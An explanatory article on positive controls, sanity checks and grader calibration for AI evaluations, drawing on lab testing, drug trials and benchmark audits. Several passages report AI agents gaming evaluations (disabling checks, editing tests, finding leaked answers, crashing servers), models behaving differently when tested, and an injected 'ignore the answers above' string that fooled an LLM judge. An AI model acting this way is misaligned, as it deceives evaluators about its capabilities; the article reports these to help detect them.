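# Positive controls and sanity checks for AI evaluations

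## Why a null result needs a control

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to check whether a new model has abilities that would make it dangerous to release. Positive controls and sanity checks test the evaluation itself. The experimenter runs it on cases where the answer is already clear and checks whether it gets them right.

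A null result, in which the evaluation shows no effect or no difference, needs a control most. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the model scores no higher than an older one that plainly could not. The new model may also lack the ability, or the evaluation may be unable to detect it. The score would be the same in both cases, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

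McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. A result that rules out a capability is a null result that someone intends to act on.

### Where a real difference can disappear

An evaluation has five parts: the system tested, the tasks, the elicitation (the prompting, tools or training used to bring out a model's best performance), the grader (the person, program or model that scores the outputs) and the statistics used to draw a conclusion from the scores. A fault in any of them can hide a real difference.

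A model with its safeguards switched on may refuse tasks that it could do. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or a failure to push hard enough against the safeguards. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) documents from several published incidents. An evaluation can also miss real differences when its tasks are so hard that every model fails, so easy that every model passes, or too few to distinguish a real gap from chance.

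Elicitation and grading both went wrong in a case from December 2025 involving CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark with their standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and got 42%. The team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the score rose to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code.

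Carlini also found errors in the grading. The team had run each task by hand three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval around their own results. On some tasks the three runs agreed exactly, so the interval had zero width and the grader rejected answers that differed only by floating-point rounding. Other tasks had more than one valid reading, and the grader accepted only one. The team re-marked eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth that had become impossible because a dataset had gone offline. These corrections brought the score to 95%, for the same model that had earlier scored 42%.

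### Controls in a virus test

Laboratories face the same problem, and their terms also apply to AI evaluations. A positive control is a case where the experimenter knows the effect is present, so a working test must detect it. A negative control is a case where the experimenter knows the effect is absent, so a working test must not detect it. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the effect that the test detects, and specificity is the share of cases without the effect that it correctly marks as negative.

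The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention builds both kinds of control into the instructions for its COVID-19 test (CDC, 2023). The test copies genetic material repeatedly, and a fluorescent signal crosses a threshold if the target sequence is present. In every run, the laboratory includes a sample of manufactured RNA containing the target sequences, which must test positive, and a sample of plain water, which must test negative. If either gives the wrong result, the laboratory discards the whole run and repeats it.

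The test also includes a check within each patient's sample. Besides two markers for the virus, N1 and N2, it looks for a human gene that any properly taken swab should contain. A sample with the human gene and no virus counts as "Not Detected". A sample with neither counts as "Invalid", because the swab may not have collected enough material or the RNA may have broken down in transit. If both viral markers appear, the result stands even without the human gene. Detecting the virus already shows that the sample contained usable RNA, so only a negative result needs separate proof of this.

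Water samples revealed a problem with the first lot of CDC's test kits, shipped in February 2020, when state laboratories reported signals from wells that held no virus. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues later tested that lot on a plate of mostly water-only wells (*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time*, 2021). A third viral marker, N3, gave a false signal in 97% of them, and N1 did so in 2%. The N1 signals came from contamination with a synthetic template. The N3 signals came from a design flaw that let two of the marker's own ingredients stick to each other and produce fluorescence with no virus present. A positive control could not have exposed either fault, because a kit that gives a signal in water will also give one when the virus is present.

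A positive control also shows only that a test can detect effects about as strong as the control's own. When CDC diluted a known sample step by step, its test detected the N1 marker in 20 of 20 attempts at about three copies of RNA per microlitre, 19 of 20 at one copy, and 13 of 20 at about a third of a copy. Likewise, an AI evaluation that easily separates a very strong model from a very weak one may still miss a modest gap between two good ones.

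### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators had to work out how much evidence a finding of "no difference" provides, because companies wanted to use such findings to get drugs approved. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) gives their answer. It is the American edition of ICH E10, a guideline that the International Conference on Harmonisation finalized in July 2000. The European regulator, EMA, still lists the guideline as current on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

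The central term is assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. It depends on how researchers actually ran the study, so even a well-designed trial can lack it if they conducted it poorly.

Suppose a company compares its new drug with an established one and patients do equally well on both. This could mean that both drugs worked, or that neither worked in that trial. Patients may have skipped their doses, recovered by themselves, or never had the disease. Doctors who know that everyone is on an active drug may read a borderline blood pressure as normal. All of these shrink the observed difference between a good drug and a useless one. In an AI evaluation, a task that every model passes is much like a patient who would have recovered anyway.

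The FDA lists conditions, including depression, anxiety and angina, in which drugs known to work regularly fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. If a trial finds no difference between two drugs for such a condition, the result is very hard to interpret.

A trial that finds a difference has thereby demonstrated its assay sensitivity, but when a trial finds none, researchers need other evidence that it could have detected one. They can cite similar past trials that reliably separated working drugs from placebos, if they ran the new trial in the same way. A three-arm trial provides stronger evidence by giving some patients the new drug, some the established drug and some a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the new drug has probably failed. If all three groups have similar results, the trial has failed and doesn't show whether the new drug works.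 The AI equivalent is to test the new model alongside one that has the capability and one that lacks it. Experimenters can use models already known to differ in this way or create the difference, for example by training a model to have the capability.

The guideline's remarks on side effects are the most relevant to dangerous-capability testing, because in both cases a null result is reassuring. To conclude that a drug does not cause some harm, researchers must know that they would have seen the harm if it had occurred. The FDA therefore says that such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it. By the same reasoning, an evaluation meant to show that a model lacks a capability should include a system that has it. STREAM's summary checklist has no such item. Its closest item is the human baseline, which can show that the tasks are solvable and that the grader accepts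 good answers, but does not test how well the model's capabilities were elicited.

Incentives are another reason to include a control. A company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has a strong incentive to run a careful trial, since most mistakes make that harder to show. FDA warns that when the aim is to show no difference, the incentive to avoid mistakes that blur the comparison may be much weaker. Some incentive remains, because noisy measurement widens the margin of error and can make a claim of similarity harder to support. A developer hoping to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability is in much the same position, since poor elicitation and an over-strict grader both make that result more likely.

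### Reading a new result against the two controls

An evaluation can pass or fail each control, and what a new result is worth depends on the combination.

| Positive control | Negative control | A new positive result | A new null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | Evidence that the effect is present | Evidence that no effect as large as the control's is present |
| Passed | Failed | Uninterpretable, since the evaluation also gives positives where there is no effect | Possibly sound, if the fault does nothing except add false positives |
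| Failed | Passed | Possibly real, and worth repeating after a repair | Uninterpretable, since the evaluation misses effects that are there |
| Failed | Failed | No conclusion | No conclusion |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on null results, because a broken evaluation that never finds anything passes every negative control and can look merely cautious. The "possibly" entries can help decide what to investigate next, but they don't justify publishing a result. Someone who does not yet know why a control failed cannot be sure that the fault pushes results in only one direction, which is a good reason for CDC's stricter rule of discarding the run. When both controls fail, the cause may be as simple as a scoring script with its pass and fail codes swapped.

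### How much a null result should change a belief

We can quantify this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have some capability, so the probability before testing (the prior) is 20%. If the evaluation has a specificity of 95%, 760 of the 800 models without the capability will correctly get a null result.

With a sensitivity of 90%, the evaluation misses 20 of the 200 models that have the capability. That makes 780 nulls in all, 20 of them wrong, and the probability that a model with a null result has the capability after all is 20/780, or about 2.6%. With a sensitivity of 30% the evaluation misses 140. The probability is then 140/900, or about 15.6%, hardly lower than the 20% before anyone ran the test. In general, for a prior p, sensitivity s and specificity c:

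P(present | null) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

If sensitivity falls to 5%, the answer is exactly 20%. The evaluation then gives positives at the same rate whether or not the capability is there, so its null result carries no information.

Specificity has little effect on how much a null result tells us. If specificity falls from 95% to 70% while sensitivity stays at 90%, the probability that the capability is present after a null rises only from 2.6% to 3.4%. The probability after a positive changes much more, falling from 82% to 43%. Low sensitivity mainly weakens null results. A positive from the evaluation with 30% sensitivity still raises the probability from 20% to 60%, so an evaluation can be quite useful for finding a capability and nearly useless for ruling one out.

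The prior also matters, and the CDC warns that false negatives are more likely where a disease is common. If 60% of models have the capability, the probability that a model has it despite a null result is about 14% for the evaluation with 90% sensitivity and 52.5% for the one with 30% sensitivity.

Positive results, in turn, need a negative control. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, recommends building a condition that matches the real one except that the claim is false, for example by shuffling the labels, and measuring how often the system still gives the "correct" answer. In its worked example, a system picks the right option out of 100 about 90% of the time. If that rate falls to 1% under the control, which is chance, the result is about 90 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the control rate were 10% because the answer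 leaks in some other way, the ratio would be only 9.

This reasoning assumes that the evaluation's sensitivity is known, and a single positive control is not enough to establish it. An evaluation with 30% sensitivity would still pass one control 30% of the time. If it passes ten out of ten independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above about 74%. Reaching the same confidence that it is above 90% takes 29 passes in a row. These bounds apply only to cases that resemble the controls.

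### Detecting a difference and measuring the right thing

An evaluation can pass its controls and still separate models for an irrelevant reason. For example, a mathematics test made of long, wordy problems may reliably rank one model above another because the first is better at reading. A positive control that compares a model that is strong at mathematics with one that is weak will not reveal this if the stronger model is also the better reader. A negative control using two models with equal mathematical ability but different reading ability would reveal it.

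Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks and requires, among other things, that results correlate with tests of similar abilities, and only with those. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), however, AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as though it were the capability itself.

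On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two models. With the team's standard scaffold, the older Claude Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 won by 78% to 42%, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Code*. The published percentages fit a set of 45 tasks, so the older model led by about four tasks, which could easily be luck. The newer model led by sixteen, which is much less likely to be luck, but each score depends on the pairing of model and scaffold, not on the model alone. The team had assumed that one scaffold would serve all models about equally well, and they do not know why it didn't. Their best guesses are that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered a stronger one.

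## Testing the task and its scorer with runs of known outcome

CORE-Bench's grader marked some correct answers wrong because of floating-point rounding. Evaluators can find a fault like this without comparing two models, by submitting one correct answer to the grader and seeing whether it passes. Several checks of this kind take little effort, and evaluators can run them on every task before they test any model.

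### One coding task, checked five ways

Suppose an agent's task is to repair a Python function that converts durations into seconds. The function should turn "1h30m" into 5,400, but it ignores the minutes and returns 3,600. The task's author has a correct repair, called the reference solution. One group of automated tests fails on the broken code and should pass after a repair, and a second group checks that the rest of the program still works. The agent can't see any of the tests, and its repair must pass them all.

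The evaluator first submits the reference solution, which must pass. If it fails, agents may have no way to pass either. The cause could be a missing package, the wrong Python version, an outdated test or a mistake in the reference solution. If the solution passes only on some attempts, a test probably depends on something unstable, such as timing.

In the do-nothing run, the evaluator submits the broken code unchanged, and the submission must fail. A pass can mean that the starting code never contained the bug, that the tests don't check for it, or that the scorer reports success whenever no test fails, even if no tests ran. Files left over from the reference run can also produce a false pass.

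An irrelevant answer must fail too. The evaluator might add a comment to the file, or submit a correct repair for some other bug. If such an answer passes although the do-nothing run failed, the scorer is probably checking whether the agent changed something rather than whether the function works.

To make the corrupted solution, the evaluator puts one deliberate mistake into the reference solution, such as counting minutes as seconds, so that "1h30m" gives 3,630. If the corrupted solution passes, the tests are too weak. Each corruption can expose only one weakness, so it's worth trying several. Another version could return 5,400 for every input, which would pass if the tests use only the example in the task description.

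None of these runs can show that the tests are too strict, because the reference solution usually comes from the people who wrote the tests. The evaluator also needs to run a second correct solution, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen the tests, and check that it passes.

*Anchor* (2026), a benchmark of 300 business-software tasks, reports that the reference solution earned full marks on every task and the do-nothing run earned zero. The zeros rule out tasks that start already solved, but partly wrong work could still earn too much credit. The reference solution also needs to be rerun when the setting changes. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security restrictions, replays each reference solution under the strictest policy. If a policy forbids something the task requires, an agent's failure is not evidence of low ability.

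The controls should go through the same software as the real agents. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a fault that testing the scorer alone would miss. In the benchmark τ-bench, agents handle customer requests by changing a database. Its scoring function works out the correct final state by carrying out the reference solution in that same database, and it never undoes the changes. The score it returns is correct, so the benchmark's own software is unaffected. But Chen's software read the database again after scoring and found the reference solution's changes instead of the agent's. An agent that had done nothing would have appeared to reach the correct state.

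Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, and the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. Chen then tested the checks by planting seven kinds of fault in scorers. The checks caught 54 of 57 usable combinations of fault and system and raised no false alarms on the repaired scorer, but they did not transfer to a second, independently built benchmark.

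### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns checks like these into a list for benchmark developers, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, so a task that starts already solved violates it. Outcome validity means that a passing score indicates success, which is not the case when tests accept a faulty repair.

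The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The team also measured how much several of these faults changed scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
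| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (adding features to software) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model grader | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
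| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

The τ-bench result shows why it is useful to run an agent that does nothing. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scorer checks that the database has not changed, so an agent that never reads the request also passes. As a result, an agent that returned empty responses beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

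Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not fix this, because the impossible tasks do measure something. A real agent can fail them by wrongly changing the ticket. But they can't distinguish an agent that understood the rules from one that did nothing. Reporting those tasks separately, next to the do-nothing score, would at least make the problem visible.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. One attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The scorer only checked for the word "SLEEP" in the database log, so an agent could pass by including it anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This fault alone had inflated performance by 32.5%. Testing the scorer on a corrupted solution with a SLEEP command that never executes would have exposed the fault.

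### Tests that reject correct solutions

Most of those faults gave agents too much credit. Many tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, give them too little. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the whole set. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but overly strict tests are probably much rarer among them, since o3 solved those problems consistently.

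In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. The reference solution passes in these cases because it came from the same code change as the tests, so only an independent correct solution would expose the problem.

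Some models passed such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the software version that introduced the parameter, so a pass like this is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

An audit limited to failures will not find tests that are too weak. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and acknowledges that its design can estimate how often scorers wrongly fail an agent, but not how often they wrongly pass one.

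OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public split. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). A second review, with five software engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

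Some of these faults, such as weak tests, let incorrect solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review. This helps explain how the best models could pass 80.3% of the tasks when only 66% to 73% had no known fault. Lucky guesses and memorised solutions may account for the rest. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

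Reviews on this scale take a lot of expert time. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a less demanding first pass, in which a language model compares each task's instructions, reference solution, scorer and software environment to find contradictions. This check could find, for example, a test that imports a function missing from the instructions before any agent has run.

### Removing the input

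A model may also pass without using the information a task is supposed to require. To check for this, evaluators remove that information and rerun the test. They can ask a question about an image without showing the image, give the answer options without the question, or ask about a passage without supplying it. The model should then do no better than guessing.

On 200 questions with four options each, guessing scores 25% on average and usually between about 19% and 31%. Suppose a model scores 60% with the images and 45% without them. The images add only 15 points, and the model is getting many of the other answers without relying on them. The wrong options may be implausible, the answers may be common knowledge, or the questions may have been in the model's training data.

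A low score when the input is withheld doesn't prove that the questions can't be answered without it. The model may refuse to answer a question about an image it can't see, and if refusals count as wrong, the score can be low even when the wording gives clues to the answer. Telling the model to guess anyway removes most of this problem.

In part of its SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a task's ID, and the model reproduced details of both the task description and the reference solution word for word. OpenAI also used short hints to get GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce parts of reference solutions. It concluded that every frontier model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

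### Constant answers that win comparisons

The irrelevant-answer check is harder when the grader is a language model. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a judge model compares a system's answer to each of 805 instructions with GPT-4's answer and picks the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", which gives the same answer to every instruction. Ordinary constant answers, including several that contained praise for their own quality, won less than 1% of the time. A check with one of these answers would have suggested that the judge was sound.

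The researchers then wrote a constant answer that imitated the format of the judge's prompt. It contained a command to ignore the answers above and a new instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. The judge tended to pick the first answer when two looked equal, and the researchers arranged the text so that their entry won from either position. It won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for answer length, and 86.5% with an added prefix found by automated search. The best verified real model at the time won 57.5%.

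Those figures come from a GPT-4-generation judge and may not hold for newer ones. However, in their 2025 checklist study, Zhu and colleagues found the same basic fault without any attempt to trick the grader. WebArena's model grader accepted an empty reply on tasks labelled "N/A". They ask developers to show both that a model grader agrees with people and that it resists manipulation, which takes separate calibration.

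### Reading transcripts for false passes

With runs of known outcome, evaluators can find the faults they thought to test for. An agent with a command line and internet access may find others. Evaluators can't tell from its score how it passed, but they often can from the transcript, a step-by-step record of its messages and commands.

Reiter, in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, recommends spending an hour or two looking through a sample of the data, outputs and scores for anything strange. Results that seem too good to be true or match too neatly deserve particular suspicion. In a project that tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, Reiter and his colleagues noticed that two systems had identical performance. A software bug in preparing the outputs for evaluation had caused the match.

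Reading a small sample of transcripts can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 0.2% of its runs, reading 100 random transcripts has about an 18% chance of finding a case. At a rate of 4.8%, the chance is over 99%. Both rates come from evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports CAISI's search of its old transcripts for cheating. They count a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, whatever the model intended. This includes "solution contamination", where the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task.

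On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models found published answers online in 0.3% of runs. In 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, they passed after looking up newer versions of the code, and in 0.2% they passed by means such as disabling checks. In 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models crashed the target server with generic attacks instead of exploiting the specified flaw. GPT-4o did this by sending the server an endless stream of random data. These rates are all lower bounds.

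Averages across models can also understate the problem for a single model. CAISI traced all five cases of disabled checks and similar tricks on SWE-bench Verified to OpenAI's o4-mini. They made up 1% of the model's 498 runs, enough to matter in a close comparison. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, models edited the test files, but the scorer restores those files before grading.

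In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had three language models read each transcript. CAISI gave them a list of known tricks, the original score and the intended solution, and each model rated its confidence that the transcript showed cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI kept cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful cheat it reported. Including the intended solution helped the models recognise passes that had reached the goal some other way.

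Evaluators can close a loophole once they know about it, but some fixes could make the evaluation less accurate. CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is taking its coding evaluations fully offline. Its cybersecurity evaluations will still allow package installation and approved websites, because real security researchers use these and a total ban could lead CAISI to underestimate what a model can do. The CVE-Bench instructions now also state that crashing the server without using the specified flaw counts as a failure.

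Evaluators can also build tasks with no legitimate solution, so that any pass must come from cheating. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI findings describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made for this purpose. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. A scorer that was reliable with last year's models may therefore wrongly pass newer models that cheat.

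Failed runs are also worth reading, especially before an evaluator concludes that a model lacks an ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that its reviewers found problems including refusals and faults in tool use, neither of which a score alone would reveal.

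## Calibrating human and model graders

Automated tests can check whether a function returns the correct number, but some evaluations need a person or a language model to make a judgement, such as whether medical advice is unsafe. Human and model graders both make mistakes, so evaluators calibrate a grader by having it grade outputs that already have trustworthy labels and counting each kind of mistake.

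### Building a labelled set

Suppose a language model will grade 10,000 answers to medical questions and flag the unsafe ones. The evaluators first collect a few hundred answers, from plainly safe to plainly dangerous, with plenty of borderline ones. Several clinicians label every answer without seeing each other's labels, the grader's verdicts or the name of the model that wrote it. They settle disagreements by a rule they chose in advance, such as a majority vote. If they disagree often, the definition of "unsafe" probably needs revising before the evaluators calibrate the grader.

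The evaluators use part of this set to write and adjust the grader's instructions. They hold the rest back until the instructions are final, because a grader will look better on the examples it was tuned on than on new ones. They then use the held-back answers to measure the grader's sensitivity to unsafe answers separately from its specificity on safe ones.

Labels taken from existing records can be unreliable. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a tool that searches code for leaked passwords and keys. Developers sometimes dismiss its alerts because they have already replaced the key or because they want to get on with their work. A dismissed alert therefore isn't necessarily a false alarm, and GitHub recommends manually reviewing important or ambiguous groups of cases.

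When unsafe answers are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so evaluators may want to label extra answers from those the grader flagged. They then have to weight the results to reflect the full set of answers. Suppose the grader flags 500 of 10,000 answers. Clinicians label 100 of the flagged answers and find 60 unsafe, then label 400 of the others and find 4 unsafe. Scaling these rates up to all 10,000 answers gives about 300 unsafe answers caught and about 95 missed, a sensitivity of 76%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 60 of 64, or 94%. Because the weighted estimate relies on only four observed misses, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 92%.

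### What overall agreement hides

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and a grader catches 5 of them and wrongly flags 10 safe ones. It agrees with the clinicians on 97.5% of answers but misses three-quarters of the unsafe ones. A grader that passed every answer would agree with the clinicians on 98%.

Correlation can mislead in the same way. If three models give unsafe answers 4%, 8% and 12% of the time, a grader that catches a quarter of those answers and raises no false alarms will report 1%, 2% and 3%. These figures correlate perfectly with the true rates and rank the models correctly, but they understate how often each model is unsafe by a factor of four.

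*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model used to check AI agents that handled customer transactions. It detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no defects.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

A grader's flags include the true cases it catches and the false alarms it raises:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

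Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity flags 12% of answers. If its specificity is 95%, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. If its specificity is 90%, the corrected rate is 0.02/0.70, or about 2.9%, and about 97 of every 120 flags are false alarms. At 85% specificity the formula gives −4.6%, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the result is negative whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. A negative result means either that chance produced unusually few flags or that the specificity estimate is wrong for these answers.

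The formula doesn't help when a grader flags nothing. If the grader raises no false alarms, an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero, whatever its sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* concludes that only independent human labels could put a limit on the true rate in the batch where its grader flagged nothing.

By the same algebra, if a grader's error rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. Such errors make a null result more likely even when they favour neither model.

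Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model graders and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. This uncertainty can widen the interval considerably. Suppose the earlier 12% observed rate came from 1,000 answers, and the evaluators estimated 80% sensitivity from 100 unsafe answers and 95% specificity from 100 safe ones. If both estimates were exact, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 12%, but with Lee and colleagues' method it runs from about 2% to 15%.

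Most of the extra width comes from specificity, because safe answers are so common that a small increase in the false-alarm rate adds many flags. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two groups. Here it would assign about 157 of the 200 labels to safe answers and narrow the interval from about 13 points to 11.

Evaluators could also skip the model grader and estimate the rate from the human labels alone. According to Lee and colleagues, even in the most favourable case, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the estimate from human labels alone. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

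### Hidden checks on human raters

These corrections treat human labels as correct, but raters can be careless or unable to hear or see the difference they are asked to judge. Evaluators can check raters by hiding items with known answers among the real ones.

MUSHRA, a listening test for audio systems, includes hidden positive and negative controls. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out the rules. Listeners hear several versions of a clip about ten seconds long and score each from 0 to 100, with the original recording available for comparison. One version, the hidden reference, is an unlabelled copy of the original and should score near the top. At least two others, the anchors, should score lower because they are copies with the higher frequencies removed, one above 3.5 kHz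 and one above 7 kHz.

The standard excludes listeners who score the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of items, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. It makes an exception when more than a quarter of listeners score that anchor above 90 on the same item. In that case, the filtering may have done little audible damage to the clip, so the control is probably at fault.

Machine-translation researchers use similar checks. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) gave paid online workers 100 translations at a time, about 20 of which were checks. Some repeated an earlier translation exactly, and others were copies with randomly substituted words. A reliable worker should score the repeats about the same and the damaged copies lower. Of the 225 workers who read the translations as text, only 42 passed.

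Even after this filtering, the human translation ranked below every machine system. The damaged copies test whether a worker notices nonsense, which is much easier than judging between two fluent translations. Haq and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations and mark down human ones that depart from the reference wording. In an earlier study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked individual errors. Their judgements showed a large gap between human and machine translations and correlated poorly with crowd ratings.

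Exclusion can also bias a result when the check rests on a doubtful assumption. MUSHRA's rule assumes that the original recording is the best version, but modern synthetic speech can sound as good as a human recording or better. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) tested three speech systems in Hindi and Tamil. In blind pairwise comparisons, Tamil listeners slightly preferred one system to the human recording. A listener with that preference who scored the recording below 90 could be excluded for an accurate judgement. As the researchers tightened the exclusion rule for the Hindi ratings, the systems stayed in the same order but their scores fell, while the human recording's score rose.

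The anchor failed in Hindi too, scoring 71 while the three speech systems scored 64 to 68. The researchers had made it by downsampling the human recording, which worsened the sound quality but kept the speaker's natural rhythm and intonation. An anchor works best when it has the kind of fault that the systems under test are likely to have.

If every check has the same right answer, raters who always give that answer will pass. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people to rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images and hid five harmless ones among them. Someone who marked everything "not harmful" would pass all five checks, so the researchers also flagged raters who chose that answer unusually often. They then read the flagged raters' responses and comments before deciding whom to drop, since a rater may have a good reason for an unusual rating.

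It helps to choose the rule for excluding raters before seeing the results, and to report the results with and without the excluded raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports its main results under three rules, which leave between 156 and 165 people, and its conclusions hold under all three. The choice matters more when a rule removes many people. In an experiment in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), filtering cut 60 raters to 29 and increased the measured effects. The filter may have removed noise, but a filter that selects people who agree with the experimenter would also increase the effects.

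### Planted errors for model graders

The corrupted-solution check for coding tasks also works on model graders. Evaluators can insert a mistake into a correct answer or reverse its conclusion, for instance by changing "do not take these together" to "these are safe to take together". When a grader compares two answers, evaluators can also swap their order and check that the grader still prefers the same answer.

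Planted errors can show which mistakes a grader misses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the planted fault was skipping a necessary laboratory check. The grader also missed this fault in unaltered runs. A rule-based checker flagged nine of the 587 it had accepted, and in each the agent had rightly ordered nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified that decision.

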